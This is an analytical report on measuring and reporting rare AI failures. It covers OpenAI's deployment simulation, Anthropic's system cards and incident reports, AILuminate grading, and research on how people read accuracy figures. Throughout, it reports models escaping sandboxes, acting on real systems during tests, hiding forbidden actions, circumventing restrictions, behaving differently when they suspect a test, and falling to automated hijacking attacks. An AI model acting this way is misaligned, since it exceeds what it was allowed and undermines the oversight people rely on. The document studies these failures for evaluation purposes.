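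Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls to files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had only basic information, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, at least to this judge, but it doesn't show that forecasts for agents are accurate.

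### What the sample can't contain

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's business. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from Enterprise customers, the API and the coding tool Codex, along with temporary chats, employees' chats and anything with an attached file. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hospital that builds on the API would therefore be relying on a forecast made without any API conversations. Excluding temporary chats also matters because people may well use them for the requests they least want on record.

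Another limit is that OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In the running example, such a behaviour could still occur nearly 25 times a month.

The limit is higher for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, because the audit has to detect it first. For their check of GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They then calculated how common a new kind would have to be for ten appearances to be almost certain. With 700,000 conversations, the threshold was about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. That rate would produce 20 cases on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The audit found nothing new, so any new misbehaviour was probably rarer than that. But at 5 million conversations a month, one in 35,000 is about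 140 cases a month. A simulation with 200,000 conversations, roughly the number available from GPT-5.2, would have a threshold of 0.01%, or 500 cases a month.

There is little evidence that the audit detects everything that appears ten times. OpenAI knew of only one new misalignment in these deployments, calculator hacking. The audit did find it when tested afterwards on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the first model to show this behavior. However, calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence that the audit would detect subtler misalignment.

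A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet the company in the running example would expect one every two months. Developers therefore still need stress tests, in which they deliberately create the dangerous situation. Stress tests can also cover attacks and tools that no past conversation contains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards. This would detect somewhat rarer failures, but only those that old conversations can trigger.

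### A version for outsiders

Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and most are very short.

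In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be far off. The range that contained 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's errors extended to a factor of about 11.

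Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts for one behaviour, hiding uncertainty, became about three times worse. The method did much worse on the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results, and old chats contain few tasks of that kind.

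Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safeguards as in ChatGPT, which an outside evaluator using the API may not get. Only OpenAI could check the forecasts, because only it had the real rates.

Researchers can at least use WildChat to give different companies' models the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag responses as misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated stress tests, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical. Perhaps ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up, and is less informative about rare, serious failures than its purpose suggests. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation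 is right. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models.

### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

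Models sometimes mention, unasked, that they might be in a test. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme against the people overseeing it, it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. In those simulations, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of style.

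In conventional tests, newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it, but in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, a judge found signs inside the model that it thought it was being tested and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for saying very little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

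In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between test and real behavior was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

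So a reader can't simply adjust a good score downward because the model recognised the test. A bad score may be misleading too, if the model misunderstood what the evaluators wanted. The UK AI Security Institute has responded by building a tool that makes its tests more like real deployments.

### A forecast that can turn out wrong

GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use it helped with such requests in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies. The perfect score covered only those prompts, so nothing that happened after release could contradict it. The simulation had predicted a rate of 12.0 per 100,000, which a company can check by counting cases after release. For a service that sends 5 million replies a month, the predicted rate would mean 600 cases and the actual rate 570.

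An official who gets such a forecast can ask in advance what the developer will do if the real rate is, say, three times as high. This works only if the forecast is dated. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on 20 April with ones from an improved simulation. By then people had been using the model for weeks, but no one on the team had looked at the outcomes.

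The team found two mistakes. Someone had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was. The estimates based on the hard prompts also contained an error. The simulation appeared to beat those estimates convincingly before the corrections (p = 0.006), but the result was borderline afterwards (p = 0.047). The team already knew the outcomes when it made the corrections, so it does not treat this result as confirmation. The paper gives the results at each stage.

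OpenAI still owns the conversations, makes the forecasts and checks their accuracy. In November 2026 it agreed to let staff from Transluce, a group that studies AI behaviour, work in its offices for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and will report to both OpenAI and the public.

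## What published safety reports tell readers about rare failures

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were in cases per 100,000 replies, so anyone who knows their traffic can convert them to cases per month. Few published safety figures allow this. Readers usually have to supply the traffic figure, because a developer can't know how many conversations a hospital or a bank will have. But readers depend on the developer for the failure rate, the range around it and some account of how bad the failures are.

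### The best-aligned model, and a higher risk

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that it acted most closely in line with what its developers and users intended. Yet Anthropic rated the overall risk of the model acting harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

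Both statements can be true, because the failure rate is only one part of the risk:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of harmful attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose an old model handles a million tasks a month and makes 10 harmful attempts, one of which succeeds. A new model makes only 5 harmful attempts per million tasks, but it handles 4 million tasks a month, and one in five of its attempts succeeds. It therefore makes 20 harmful attempts a month, four of which succeed. The new model attempts harm half as often per task but causes four times as many harmful outcomes, and each outcome might also do more damage.

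These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reasons similarly, estimating separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely its own monitoring and security are to stop it. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, which also made it better at getting around restrictions. In the model's system card, Anthropic adds that staff had come to use it more broadly, often with more access and less supervision, because it was so reliable. Its good average performance therefore contributed to the greater exposure to rare failures.

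Assessed risk can also rise because the evidence has weakened. Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models because the jump in ability was unusually large. In September it raised its risk rating for Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its automated audit had found less misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, though slightly more than in Opus 5.

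An official can't put any of this into a calculation. The *Alignment Risk Update* illustrates the size of the harm with a number, a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but it gives the overall rating in words. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand, and another one in a million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but he wants to know what biology result would have triggered the next threshold. That seems a fair request, since outsiders can't check whether a threshold has been crossed unless they know where it is.

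### Fewer than 100 cases in 10 million

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that, in internal testing, earlier versions of the model sometimes did things they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide what they had done. This happened in less than 0.001% of interactions, or fewer than 100 cases in every 10 million.

A ceiling like this is useful, but it is compatible with either 99 cases or two in 10 million interactions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases or interactions alongside it. It describes three cases, which would be less than 0.001% only if there were more than 300,000 interactions, but a reader can't tell whether there were half a million or half a billion. The figure also covers only the cases the company noticed. If its monitoring missed half of all cases, there could be almost 200 in 10 million.

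Anthropic also reports a lower figure from automated monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, which found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts. The two figures are compatible because a transcript can contain many interactions and the lower figure includes only clear cases. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use, where there is more opportunity for a cover-up.

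It found no clear case in the final version of the model. By the rule of three, the company would need 3 million transcripts without a cover-up to show that the final version's rate is below one in a million. With only 300,000, a rate of one in 100,000 (0.001%) would still be possible, the same as the ceiling for the earlier versions.

The card's account of severity is better. Anthropic describes individual incidents in some detail and reports that all the severe ones involved earlier versions. These descriptions let readers judge how much a similar incident would matter in their own organisation, but not what share of the cases were as bad as the ones Anthropic chose to describe.

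### What "rare" and "very rare" mean

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses "rare" for behaviours that appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and "very rare" for those that appeared in less than 0.001%. A completion is one stretch of output from the model, and an agent may need hundreds for a single task.

The unit therefore affects how many cases "very rare" allows. If each of the 5 million monthly conversations in the running example took one completion, the term would allow up to 50 cases a month. If the customer instead used agents for 5 million tasks a month, and each task took 100 completions, it would allow up to 5,000.

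The term "very rare" describes only frequency. The behaviours Anthropic lists as "very rare" include attempts to launch further agents with their permission checks switched off, which could be serious, and web addresses with the wrong ending, which mostly waste time. Some of the counted cases did no harm because another safeguard blocked the command, so a reader who multiplies the rate by their traffic gets an upper limit on the number of attempts, including some that would have no effect.

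Anthropic's monitoring combines ordinary work by its staff with transcripts from tests. If the tests provoke misbehaviour more often than ordinary work does, the combined rate overstates the rate in ordinary work. A customer whose tasks differ from those of Anthropic's staff may also see a different rate. Anthropic also judges that the model circumvents restrictions "at a rate probably below" that of Mythos 5. Readers cannot check this from an upper limit for each model, since 80 cases per million and 8 cases per million are both under 0.01%.

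The same card explains one incident more fully. An outside partner found that, in one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay. Anthropic rates the severity as low because the model didn't hide what it had done, changed nothing outside the test and used no hacking techniques. A reader who disagrees can say which reason they reject. How often this happens is much less certain. If there were 3,000 trials, one case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0008% to 0.19%, a more than 200-fold range.

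### Margins of error and missing totals

The card gives margins of error for some percentages without the number of prompts tested. For single harmful requests on the API, the margin was ± 0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 and ± 0.16 for Opus 5. If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent prompts, they would fit tests of about 3,600 prompts for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 could have faced fewer prompts, or Anthropic could have calculated the two margins differently, but readers would need the totals to tell.

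The usual formula for margins of error is also unreliable when failures are very few. On child safety, Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's harmless response rate as 99.90% ± 0.15%, a range that extends to an impossible 100.05%. Opus 5 scored 100% and has no margin, which makes its score look exact. If that score came from 1,000 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the rate observed for Fable 5.1.

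Anthropic gives much better counts for attacks. In one test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan tried to take over a model operating a computer, and succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic notes that the difference could easily be noise. In a test on programming tasks, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. Publishing both figures helps because repeated attempts at the same scenario are far from independent.

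But these rates depend heavily on the attacker. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 scenarios, the success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. All of those successes were in replies from Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. The combined rate is fair to publish because customers get the filter and the older model along with Fable 5.1, but it doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

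The table shows how much a reader can learn from each kind of figure. The last row refers back to the estimate for GPT-5.5 that OpenAI made by replaying real conversations.

| Figure | Published rate | Uncertainty | Severity | Can a reader estimate failures per month? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's earlier versions hiding a violation | under 0.001% of interactions | ceiling only | examples | only a maximum, for similar use |
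| Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions | under 0.01% of completions | ceiling only | examples | only a maximum, for similar use |
| Fable 5.1 helping with harmful requests | 5.33% of prompts | ± 0.73 points | all failures count alike | only with the share of real requests that are similar |
| Attacks on Fable 5.1 using a computer | 0.07% of attempts | 2 of 2,800 | all successes count alike | only with the number of similar attacks |
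| GPT-5.5 producing harassment | 0.056% of turns | warning of possible bias | all violations count alike | yes, for similar traffic |

Anthropic's figures closest to ordinary use are upper limits, while its most precise figures describe attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card separates the two kinds, with one section on difficult prompts and another on forecasts based on its own staff's coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, also has long sections on whether the model's abilities count as "High" or "Critical", for example in cybersecurity. Those levels concern how much damage a model could help someone do, which is relevant to severity but doesn't indicate how often the model will fail.

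Executives who read only the summary may see no rates. In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's harmless response rate for single requests as "slightly lower" than that of Opus 5 and its results on child safety as comparable. Readers can notice a regression from these comparisons, but they can't tell how often Opus 5.5 fails unless they already know how often Opus 5 did.

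A precise percentage can also be hard to interpret. According to cheema, the 43% of audit transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 seemed to act on its suspicion of a test are those that a judge scored at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. A different cut-off would have produced a different percentage.

### One kind of incident, four rates

In 2026, Claude models acted on real outside systems during several cybersecurity tests, even though they were supposed to stay within the test. Anthropic's reports about this give more totals than is usual, and they show that the failure rate depends heavily on which total one divides by.

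- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.
- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns other tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That is one in 47,000.
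- It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and, counting one more incident it had found in the meantime, ended up with four. That is one in 120 million.
- An automated first scan had picked out 9.2 million of those transcripts because they contained signs of internet access. Four incidents in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents it had missed and found no others as severe. The search was impressively large, but a failure rate based on all 481 million would be misleading, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. The rate of 9 in 43 is more relevant to an organisation that runs similar security tests with the internet connected and the usual safeguards off. None of the four rates can be used to forecast how often an office assistant would fail in this way.

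A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour, such as getting around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic calls their real-world impact minimal and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Readers can look up those earlier incidents to get some sense of what "less severe" means, but the comparison covers only the cases the company has found so far.

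### How AILuminate turns a rate into a grade

Some organisations go further than developers do and reduce the result to a single word. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs industry benchmarks, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how version 1.0 does this. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of specialised models then labels each reply as violating or not. The score S is the percentage of violating replies, and for most grades MLCommons compares it with the score of a reference system:

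S* = S / S(reference)

MLCommons sets the reference score by taking the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and using the worse of their scores. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | up to 1% |
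| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | from 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 6% or more |

In this example, a system graded "Good" could give a violating reply to nearly one hazardous prompt in 33, although a buyer might assume the grade means it rarely does harm. The grade mainly compares the system with its competitors, so it can change when they do. A chatbot that gives violating replies to 2.4% of prompts is Good when the reference rate is 2%, but becomes Fair if the reference improves to 1%, even though its own behavior hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend this because they want expectations to rise over time.

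The overall grade can also hide a high failure rate in one category. Suppose the 12 categories have the same number of prompts and the reference fails on 2% of them in each. A chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts in eleven categories and 13% of those about self-harm would average 2% and be graded Good overall, but Poor on self-harm. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so readers can check for this. The overall grade doesn't depend on how bad the replies were, although the paper suggests a graduated scale of safety for future versions.

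Grader errors also distort the grades. Ghosh and colleagues tuned their grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable replies. They expect this to matter less for the grades because the reference system has the same bias. That is only partly right, since adding roughly the same number of false alarms to both scores brings their ratio closer to 1. If a chatbot has 0.5% true violations and the reference has 2%, the true ratio is 0.25, which is Very Good. If the grader also flags 2% of acceptable replies, the scores become about 2.5% and 4%, the ratio rises to 0.63, and the grade falls to Good. With that grader, even a perfect chatbot couldn't earn Excellent, which doesn't depend on the reference.

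Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge several limits on how far readers should trust a grade. The error band around a result can span several grades. The prompts are single messages written by contractors, so the benchmark doesn't cover long conversations or a recorded sample of user requests. It also leaves out expert attackers, who would get many more violations. In a preliminary study by the testing firm PRISM Eval, fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement raised the success rate of prompts from 8% to 78%. When grading individual hazards, Ghosh and colleagues assume that a bad reply belongs to the same category as its prompt, but a prompt about defamation can lead to advice on committing a crime.

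BenchRisk, a related project, rates benchmarks by how likely they are to mislead their users. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor et al., 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a user could reach a wrong or unsupported conclusion, along with 196 precautions. It scores the benchmarks on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, and finds that all 26 carry significant risk on at least one of the five. Intelligibility matters most here, because readers can misunderstand a correct grade. The scores are based on the precautions a benchmark's makers have taken, so they don't measure how often readers actually draw wrong conclusions.

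### What is missing from the public record

*Evaluation Cards*, a June 2026 project by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, brings scattered results together in one format and marks what is missing. To decide what a good report should contain, they took 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy (10 of them according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). They then applied the format to roughly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

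For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt wording or the level of randomness. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the format requires. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

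A difference of that size may not matter much when comparing two models' mathematical ability, but it matters more for rare failures. If one organisation reports a pass rate of 99.9% and another reports 95%, the second organisation's reported failure rate is 50 times as high.

Reports attach a single number to a benchmark made of many parts, a problem that 10 of the 12 interviewees discussed and that also affects safety scores. Reuel and colleagues therefore link every score to the exact subset and scoring rule behind it. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH links to its accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500. A policy reader could trace a safety score to a risk category in the same way. The website has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

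This would make it easier to find a weak spot that an average hides. Readers still couldn't calculate failures per month, because the project documents tests, and the number of conversations varies by deployment. The project also collects results on far more than safety, so the percentages show how poor evaluation reporting is in general, but not whether safety results are documented better or worse than the rest.

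### Why the summaries are short

Developers and benchmark makers sometimes have good reasons for leaving information out. MLCommons offers one overall grade because nontechnical people have to answer yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I buy this system?", and they wouldn't find the answer in a 200-page system card either.

Publishing details can also do harm. Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It removed passages from the *Alignment Risk Update* that could help with misuse or reveal trade secrets, though its own staff and some outside reviewers can read them. For Fable 5.1, the company also couldn't describe two observations by partners without their permission. These are stronger reasons to withhold names and methods than to withhold a count, since an attacker learns very little from "9 of 43". Total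 traffic may well be a trade secret, but a developer can publish a rate with an interval without revealing it.

The hardest problem is that some failures are too rare to measure. Before publishing the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an older model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate, but that its list of blind spots left out how thinly the tests covered certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that such tests are inherently limited because no feasible number of them could characterise behaviours that rare. That is true of the exact rate, but the company could still publish the highest rate consistent with its test results.

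## How people interpret a stated accuracy figure

A pass rate of 99.9% misleads an executive only if the executive gives it too much weight. In some experiments where people acted on an AI system's stated accuracy, they gave a high figure too little weight. Other experiments have found a different kind of overconfidence, in which people thought a precise average made individual cases predictable, or expected a system that did well on one task to do well on another.

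### Discounting high accuracy

According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, people treat very likely outcomes as less likely than they are and very unlikely ones as more likely. Someone who read an AI system's stated accuracy this way would undervalue a high figure and overvalue a low one.

The theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight,

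w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ measures how much people distort probabilities. If γ is 1 they don't distort them at all, and smaller values mean more distortion. Kahneman and Tversky's own estimate for gains was 0.61. For a stated accuracy of 99%, this gives

w(0.99) = 0.994 / (0.994 + 0.060)^1.64 ≈ 0.91

so people would bet on the system as if it were right 91% of the time. The table also uses γ = 0.71, a later estimate for Americans.

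| Stated accuracy | Treated as, if γ = 0.61 | Treated as, if γ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 80% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

With the lower γ, a reader of the running example would treat the model as if it failed 23 times as often as it did in the test. But a decision weight is not a belief, so someone can know that a bet has a 99% chance of winning and still pay no more for it than a 91% chance would justify.

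Under the formula, the wording of a figure could also matter. When γ is 0.61, "correct 80%" has a weight of 61%, but "incorrect 20%" has a weight of 26%, which leaves 74% for success. If people apply the curve to whichever number they read, the system will look better when the label gives its error rate. But the word "incorrect" may draw attention to failure and make the system look worse, so the formula can't predict which label people will prefer.

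Simple distrust could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the stated figure is uninformative, in which case the system is right only half the time. The reader would then treat a stated 99% as about 94% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%) and a stated 10% as 14%. Some adjustment of this kind is sensible because a safety score depends so much on the prompts, the grader and the system's settings.

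Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to cancel out the distortion. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, a program can display 90% when its estimate is 80%. In one experiment, 150 American crowdworkers saw a series of rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, participants decided whether to approve loans. People's decisions followed the model's predictions significantly more closely when the program adjusted the displayed probabilities for the distortion, but making the probabilities accurate was not enough by itself. Participants reported about the same trust in the model in every version, so asking readers whether they trust a score may reveal little about how they will act on it.

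A safety report could hardly use this correction. To make readers with a γ of 0.71 act as if the pass rate were 99.9%, a developer would have to state a pass rate of 99.996%. In the running example, the developer would be claiming fewer than 200 failures a month when the expected number is 5,000.

### Following good advice too rarely

People also follow accurate systems less often than they should. Yin and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict whether someone would want to see their date again, showed them a model's prediction, and let them change their answer. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarise the results in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Participants who saw no accuracy figure gave the same final answer as the model about 75% of the time. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and stating 90% or 95% raised the share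 only to about 80%.

Someone who always follows a model with 95% accuracy will be right 95% of the time, but someone who goes against it on 20% of yes-or-no questions can be right at most 85% of the time, even if those questions include all of the model's mistakes. Responses to low accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Participants agreed with a 60% accurate model three times out of four, but they had probably often reached the same answer on their own.

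Midway through the study, participants saw how accurate the model had actually been, which cancelled out the effect of the stated figure. When failures are rare, first-hand experience can be falsely reassuring, because a manager who tries the model a few times will probably see no failures.

He and colleagues suspected that people rely too little on accurate systems because they don't understand what an accuracy figure means. They gave 281 people a loan prediction task with help from an AI system. Some participants saw no accuracy figure, some learned that the system was 75% accurate, and some also read an analogy explaining this figure in more familiar terms. The analogies did not help people judge when to follow the system, although successful ones somewhat increased their trust in it. A second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several fields, had the same result. He and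 colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants overestimated their own skill at predicting loans.

Analogies have also had mixed results in the research on medical risks that He and colleagues review. In a study by Barilli and colleagues, people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. Adding analogies lowered both ratings by one point and left the gap between them unchanged. If people read pass rates the same way, 99% and 99.9% will look nearly equally safe to them, although 99% means ten times as many failures.

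### From a single bet to a release

None of these participants had to approve a release, as an executive does. Someone who bets on a single prediction doesn't know whether it will turn out right. In the running example, some ordinary failures are practically certain, and the executive needs to know how many there will be. Someone who is too cautious to bet on a system with 99% accuracy gives too much weight to the chance of an error. The same person could still not realise that 99.9% accuracy means 5,000 failures a month, because they haven't multiplied the failure rate by the number of conversations.

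He and colleagues' explanation also fits a release decision poorly. Their participants could choose between the system's answer and their own, and may have been overconfident in their own. An executive deciding whether to release a model for 5 million conversations isn't choosing between its answers and their own, so such overconfidence wouldn't make them more cautious about the model.

The person who decides to release a model may not bear the loss if it fails. The company earns money from the model, while a customer may suffer most of the harm. Companies do face lawsuits and lost business, but an executive could still be more willing to take the risk than someone betting their own money. Yin and He also used stated accuracies between 60% and 95%, well below the pass rates in many safety reports.

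The experiments give good reason to doubt that people are always too impressed by a high accuracy figure. They don't show that someone who reads 99.9% will overestimate how many failures a deployment will have, or even estimate it correctly.

### Precise averages and unpredictable cases

There is better evidence that people misunderstand what an average means for individual cases. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) distinguish how precisely a study has measured an average from how much individual outcomes vary around it. Scientists usually show that precision with an error bar based on the standard error. If a study has 100 times as many participants, its error bar is a tenth as long, but the standard deviation, which describes the spread of individual outcomes, stays about the same.

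Zhang and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and academics. All participants saw the same findings, presented with only the precision of the average, only the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Seeing only the precision could lead even these experts to significantly overestimate the effects. Those who saw both judged the results more accurately, and their other impressions of the findings were the same on average. In an earlier study, *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020), people were also willing to pay more for a treatment when the graph showed only how precisely researchers had measured its average effect.

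The data scientists and academics saw an example adapted from a study of violent video games. Eckles (2023) quotes the original result in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*. After losing a round, people who had played a violent game punished their opponent with longer blasts of noise, on average, than people who had played a nonviolent one (6.81 versus 6.65 on a logarithmic scale). The difference was statistically significant. The reported variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.52. If the results follow a bell curve, a random player of the violent game would give a longer blast than a random player of the nonviolent game only about 59% of the time.

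Eckles accepts that experts make this mistake but doubts that a figure like the 59%, known as the probability of superiority, is much use for decisions. In his example, three equally common kinds of patient have outcomes of 5, 1 and 3 without a treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. The treatment helps two patients out of three, but a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one only a third of the time. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to use the treatment, because that depends on how to weigh two small gains against one large loss. By the same reasoning, someone who misjudges how much outcomes vary won't necessarily make a bad decision.

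A narrow error bar around a pass rate could give the same false impression of predictability. Suppose evaluators in the running example test 2 million prompts instead of 2,000 and find 2,000 failures. The 95% interval for the pass rate narrows to 99.896%–99.904%, but the next conversation is no less likely to fail, and a month of use will still produce about 5,000 failures. A reader who takes the narrow interval to mean the model is dependable would be making roughly the mistake that Zhang and colleagues measured. This is an inference, since they studied scientific findings, not AI pass rates.

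The parallel with the video game study is imperfect because individual outcomes in that study are hard to predict, whereas anyone who predicts that a conversation with this model will go well will be right 999 times in 1,000, and the danger is in the one that goes badly. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting individual outcomes where possible. That would help less here because a reader would see two failures among 2,000 dots and still not know how many conversations the model will handle.

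### Expecting one success to predict another

Readers also have to guess how a model will do on tasks that its developer didn't test. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks.

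They used these responses to train BERT, a small language model, to predict people's revised estimates. According to BERT, people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%). The researchers then compared the predicted estimates with the real performance of eight language models. They scored each comparison as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

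where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated chance that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person with a given α would use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% if α is 1, and 99% if α is 99.

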